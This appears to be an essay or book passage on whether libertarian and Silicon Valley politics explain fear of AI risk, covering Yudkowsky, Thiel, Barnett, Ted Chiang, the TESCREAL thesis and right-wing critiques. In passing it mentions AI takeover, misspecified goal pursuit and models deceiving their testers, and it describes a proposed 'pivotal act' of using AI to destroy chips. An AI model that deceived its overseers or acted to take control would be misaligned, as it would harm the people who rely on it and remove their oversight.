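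In June 2022 Yudkowsky thought people couldn't just decide not to build AI, because powerful chips were everywhere and the methods kept improving. His remaining hope was a "pivotal act", in which a small group uses a limited AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, for example by destroying the world's graphics chips. Nine months later he asked governments to shut down the big chip clusters by treaty. He still wanted to stop everyone, and had changed his mind only about who might do it. This suggests he had earlier thought governments were incapable of acting, not that they had no right to.

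### What Peter Thiel paid for

Thiel is the most famous libertarian to have funded the institute. In early 2006 he offered $100,000 to match other donations, and in 2007 he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund. MIRI later listed his foundation among its largest donors, with about $1.6 million in total.

That was a lot of money for an organisation with a handful of staff, and it may have kept the institute going. But Thiel can't have caused the institute to choose technical work over policy, because Yudkowsky had made that choice by 2001. Later donors gave far more. In 2021 alone, an anonymous supporter gave $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and Vitalik Buterin gave about $4.4 million. Thiel's gifts didn't secure lasting agreement either, since he now names Yudkowsky as an example of the modern Antichrist.

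Thiel probably had more influence as an investor. DeepMind's founders met him through the institute's 2010 conference, and his fund became one of the company's first backers. He was also among those who pledged money to OpenAI when it launched in 2015. Both companies began with the idea that a careful private group should build powerful AI before a careless one did, which is close to the institute's 2001 plan. If libertarian thinking had a large effect on the response to AI risk, it more likely came through these companies than through any influence on laws, since nobody was proposing any at the time.

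### The surprise of 2023

Many people who had worried about AI for years did not expect other people to start worrying so quickly. Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that their forecasts had relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one scenario from 2022, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. A reader, Stefan Schubert, objected that people would be much more frightened by a new technology that grew more powerful every year.

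Barnett thought that events had proved Schubert right. Over about eight months in 2023, thousands of people signed the pause letter, leading scientists warned of extinction, Congress held a hearing, Britain called a summit and President Biden issued an executive order, all while AI's effect on the economy was still tiny. Barnett took the timing to suggest that language models had alarmed people and that effective altruists had done little to cause this response. He saw a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He therefore advised the community to worry less about securing regulation and more about its quality.

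Three years later, his forecast looks more accurate about public attention than about government action. The public stayed interested, and AI became an election issue. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the state laws that passed were weaker than SB 1047, and in November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a federal law requiring outside testing.

A commenter using the name JWS replied to Barnett the next day with four explanations for the mistake. One was that Bay Area rationalists were "a hive" of libertarians who assumed that the government didn't know what it was doing and would do nothing. The other three were the community's habit of avoiding politics, its belief in a sudden leap to superintelligence, and its view of AI safety as a purely technical problem. JWS apologised for the harshness of the explanation about libertarians and accepted that it was an overly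 broad stereotype.

Barnett answered this well in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He said that he broadly shared these biases against government but that they had led him to the opposite forecast, because libertarians believe that governments regulate any frightening new technology by default. Yudkowsky himself had written that the record shows too much caution about technology, and anyone who believes that should have expected a rush of AI laws.

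Libertarian politics therefore explains one mistake better than the other. It fits Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that AI laws would be bad, and it gives a reason not to campaign for them. It does not explain why people later expected no laws at all. The belief that AI would stay hidden in a basement until the last moment explains this expectation much better, because governments would not regulate a danger they hadn't noticed.

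### A small field with little to regulate

For most of its first decade, the Singularity Institute had too few people to run a serious lobbying campaign. Legislators also had no reason to listen, because AI systems then could not hold a conversation or write a useful program. If the institute had spent its small budget on lobbying Congress in 2005, it would probably have achieved nothing or persuaded politicians that the subject was ridiculous.

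Other people who considered regulation in those years also made little progress. *Regulation and AI risk*, an entry in a reference wiki for alignment researchers, describes several early proposals as vague. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested review boards like those that approve medical experiments. In 2010 the law professor John McGinnis argued that governments should fund research on safe AI and leave AI development unregulated, partly because countries might race one another. The institute similarly argued that the competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

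Some early researchers did study governance. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, wrote a paper on AI and arms control in 2009. In 2013 he, Bostrom and Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong built a mathematical model of a race to develop AI, in which each team can skimp on safety to finish sooner. They found that the danger could increase if there were more teams or if the teams knew more about one another's progress. Bostrom's institute at Oxford set up a programme on AI governance a few years later, and in 2018 the programme's head, Allan Dafoe, published a long research agenda.

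The contrast between Oxford and Berkeley gives the political explanation some support. The two groups feared the same thing and shared some staff, but the Oxford group had fewer libertarians and did more work on policy. However, it did most of that work after 2013, once AI had started to improve quickly, and it was a university research centre, where writing papers about international relations is ordinary work. Politics probably made the Berkeley institute slower to take up policy, though nobody can estimate well how much slower.

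### The Californian Ideology

Critics who see the fear of AI as a product of Silicon Valley's politics often start from *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), an essay that is hardly about AI. It described a new faith that combined the personal freedom of the hippies with free-market economics. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and nobody can redirect it, held the two together. On this view, the internet would inevitably free everyone and shrink the state, so there was no point in arguing about what kind of internet people wanted.

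Barbrook and Cameron taught at the University of Westminster and were firmly on the left. In an interview with Schneider (*Polemic Becomes Canon*, 2023), Barbrook named Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* as an inspiration. Their best evidence was financial. American taxpayers had paid for much of the early computer industry through the defence budget, and IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the Defense Department's request. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the chip market, Californian libertarians happily joined a state-organised cartel.

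The essay mentions the "Extropian cult" once, as a fashion that European artists were copying. Its only passage on AI compares the search for thinking machines to a slave-owner's wish for a servant who can't rebel. Barbrook and Cameron considered the wish hopeless, because people would always have to invent, build and maintain the machines.

This fits enthusiasts such as Andreessen, who also thinks that interference with markets and technology will backfire, but it poorly describes people who want to stop AI, since a determinist would not bother to try. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which connects the Californian Ideology to transhumanism and effective accelerationism, treats longtermism as a special case. Concern for the far future can lead someone to warn against AI or to insist on building it.

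### Ted Chiang and the strawberry picker

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) tried to explain why technologists fear AI. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists found this plausible, when most people found it absurd, because they already worked for organisations that behave this way. He said that start-ups pursue growth with no thought for the consequences and try to destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly.

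The blog post *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022) reprints the central steps of Chiang's argument. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a kind genie or a mathematician lost in abstract proofs. He argued that people in Silicon Valley imagine a ruthless capitalist because that is what they know. This imagined AI also lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Chiang thought companies lack it too, because markets don't reward managers for using their own insight. According to Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), he concluded that capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

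Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble dangerous AIs, because both pursue a narrow goal and ignore everything else people value. But he thought this was no evidence that dangerous AI is impossible, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants is no evidence that engineers will never build a fusion plant. He also corrected the history by pointing out that the modern argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who Alexander thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took it up before the technology billionaires did.

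Alexander's readers noticed that he had hardly discussed whether AI is dangerous. One answered that if a superintelligence could take almost any form, as Chiang argued, it would be strange to assume that most of those forms are safe to live with. Another thought that Alexander had misread the essay, and that Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and only used AI to illustrate them.

That reading makes Chiang's argument much stronger. Companies under pressure to grow are building AI, so their lack of insight is part of the danger. Hibbard said almost the same in 2003, and he feared both AI and the companies that would own it. Chiang later told an interviewer that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology", according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. A person can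 accept that view and still support every safety law described so far.

But projection is almost impossible to test as an explanation of why people are afraid. Chiang can say that technologists who admire capitalism have hidden their doubts about it from themselves, and that those who criticise it are expressing those doubts.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the most detailed historical case in an April 2024 paper, which is also the fullest defence of their acronym TESCREAL. Besides the movements already mentioned, the acronym covers singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming soon, and cosmism, a hope of spreading through space. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the pair wanted to know how building artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal. AGI means an AI that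 can do any mental task a person can.

Gebru and Torres trace the goal to eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) sets out their argument in detail. A first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and a second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine improving people within one generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies grew from it or share its members. They also find a preoccupation with IQ in both waves, and a shared story in which technology brings either paradise or the end of the world.

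Some of their evidence is strong. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also cite messages from the extropians' list in 1996, including one in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in January 2023. The sympathy for "human biodiversity" in LessWrong's surveys suggests that such ideas did not disappear with the extropians.

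The link between Huxley and the extropians is weaker. Max More's magazine appeared about 30 years after Huxley's essay, and most of the writers More recommended on politics and economics were economists. The case that this history explains people's present motives is weaker still. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know where they came from. If so, the history can explain how building AGI became a respectable goal, but not why a particular engineer pursues it.

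They also argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies, because a company that presents itself as protecting humanity can draw attention away from harm it is already doing, such as exploiting workers or using huge amounts of energy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and argues that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the bundle to build AGI first. That description fits the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants all of them to stop.

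*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related charge, that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to affect them. That may be true of some billionaires, but it can't be the whole explanation, since many people who are vulnerable to AI's more ordinary harms worry about extinction too.

### Replies to the thesis

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label identifies something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but both expect AI to transform the world and think human minds are nothing special. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar. A visitor to Silicon Valley needs someone to point out such shared assumptions.

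Critics go wrong when they assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within 30 years, not on what they believe about future generations. Brennan also points out that Torres, who co-authored the thesis, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The thesis's best-known target wants much the same policy.

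The political surveys are evidence against the idea that libertarianism explains the fear of AI. Most rationalists and effective altruists are left of centre, and no published figures show that the libertarians among them worry more about AI. The surveys are weaker evidence against Gebru and Torres's argument, because they never claimed that everyone in the TESCREAL bundle was a libertarian.

Scientists outside these groups are a better test. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the goal people had given it when they wanted something else. He had earlier written to warn a trade-union leader that automation would destroy jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. He had moved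 from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly because he disliked Ronald Reagan's politics and military funding for AI.

Supporters of the thesis can reply that today's scientists have read Bostrom. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited him in writing about "rogue AI" in 2023, Gebru said Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Bengio may well have learned some arguments from Bostrom. But if worrying about AI is enough to make someone a member of the bundle, membership can't explain why people worry.

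*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces TESCREAL critics' complaints about secular religion to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. The complaints could still be true even if the post is right about their origin.

### Is AI safety a left-wing project?

Some critics on the right describe AI safety as a way for the left to control a new technology. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation passed, and blamed it for the growing number of state AI laws. The Trump administration has linked such complaints to "woke AI", meaning systems it thinks give politically biased answers.

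There is also evidence for this charge. Effective altruism leans left. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given more money to AI safety than almost anyone, is also a major donor to the Democrats. Anthropic has hired several officials from the Biden administration. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included both tests for dangerous abilities and measures against discrimination. The best argument is that developers can use the same training to make a model refuse to help build a weapon or refuse to discuss immigration, so an official with power over one kind of refusal may gain power over the other.

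But the laws that safety advocates have supported don't look like a plan for controlling speech. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with catastrophes and don't regulate the political content of a model's output. Mowshowitz defended SB 1047 while campaigning to repeal other regulations. National conservatives, who have no wish to help the Democrats, want stricter limits on AI than most Democrats do.

The accusations from left and right can both be partly true about who was involved. Libertarians were prominent among the early writers, and liberals supplied much of the later money and staff. But the accusations conflict about motive. The left says companies and their allies spread fear of extinction to distract the public from harms that the state should regulate now, while the right says they spread it to justify more regulation. A company could want both, if it hoped to escape rules about present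 harms while burdening its rivals with rules about future ones. That charge applies only to particular companies, though, and it would not explain why Hibbard, Hinton or a volunteer at PauseAI is afraid.

### The origin of a belief and its truth

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. But a belief's origins do affect how much other people should learn from the fact that someone holds it. If a group would fear AI whether or not AI was dangerous, its fear is no evidence of danger.

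Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then learns that a group of well-informed people is worried. If there is a 90% chance that the group would worry about a real danger and a 30% chance that it would worry about a false one, the estimate should rise to about 14%. If ideology gives the group a 90% chance of worrying whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 5%. So even if the arguments of Chiang or of Gebru and Torres succeeded completely, they would give the listener a reason to disregard the group's worry, but no reason to go below 5%.

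The listener would then have to judge the arguments and experiments directly. Whether a model deceives its testers doesn't depend on the politics of the person who designed the test, and a researcher who despises transhumanism can repeat the experiment. The listener would also have to discount the opinions of people who aren't afraid of AI. Andreessen invests in AI companies and distrusts regulators, so he would probably say that AI was safe whether or not it was.
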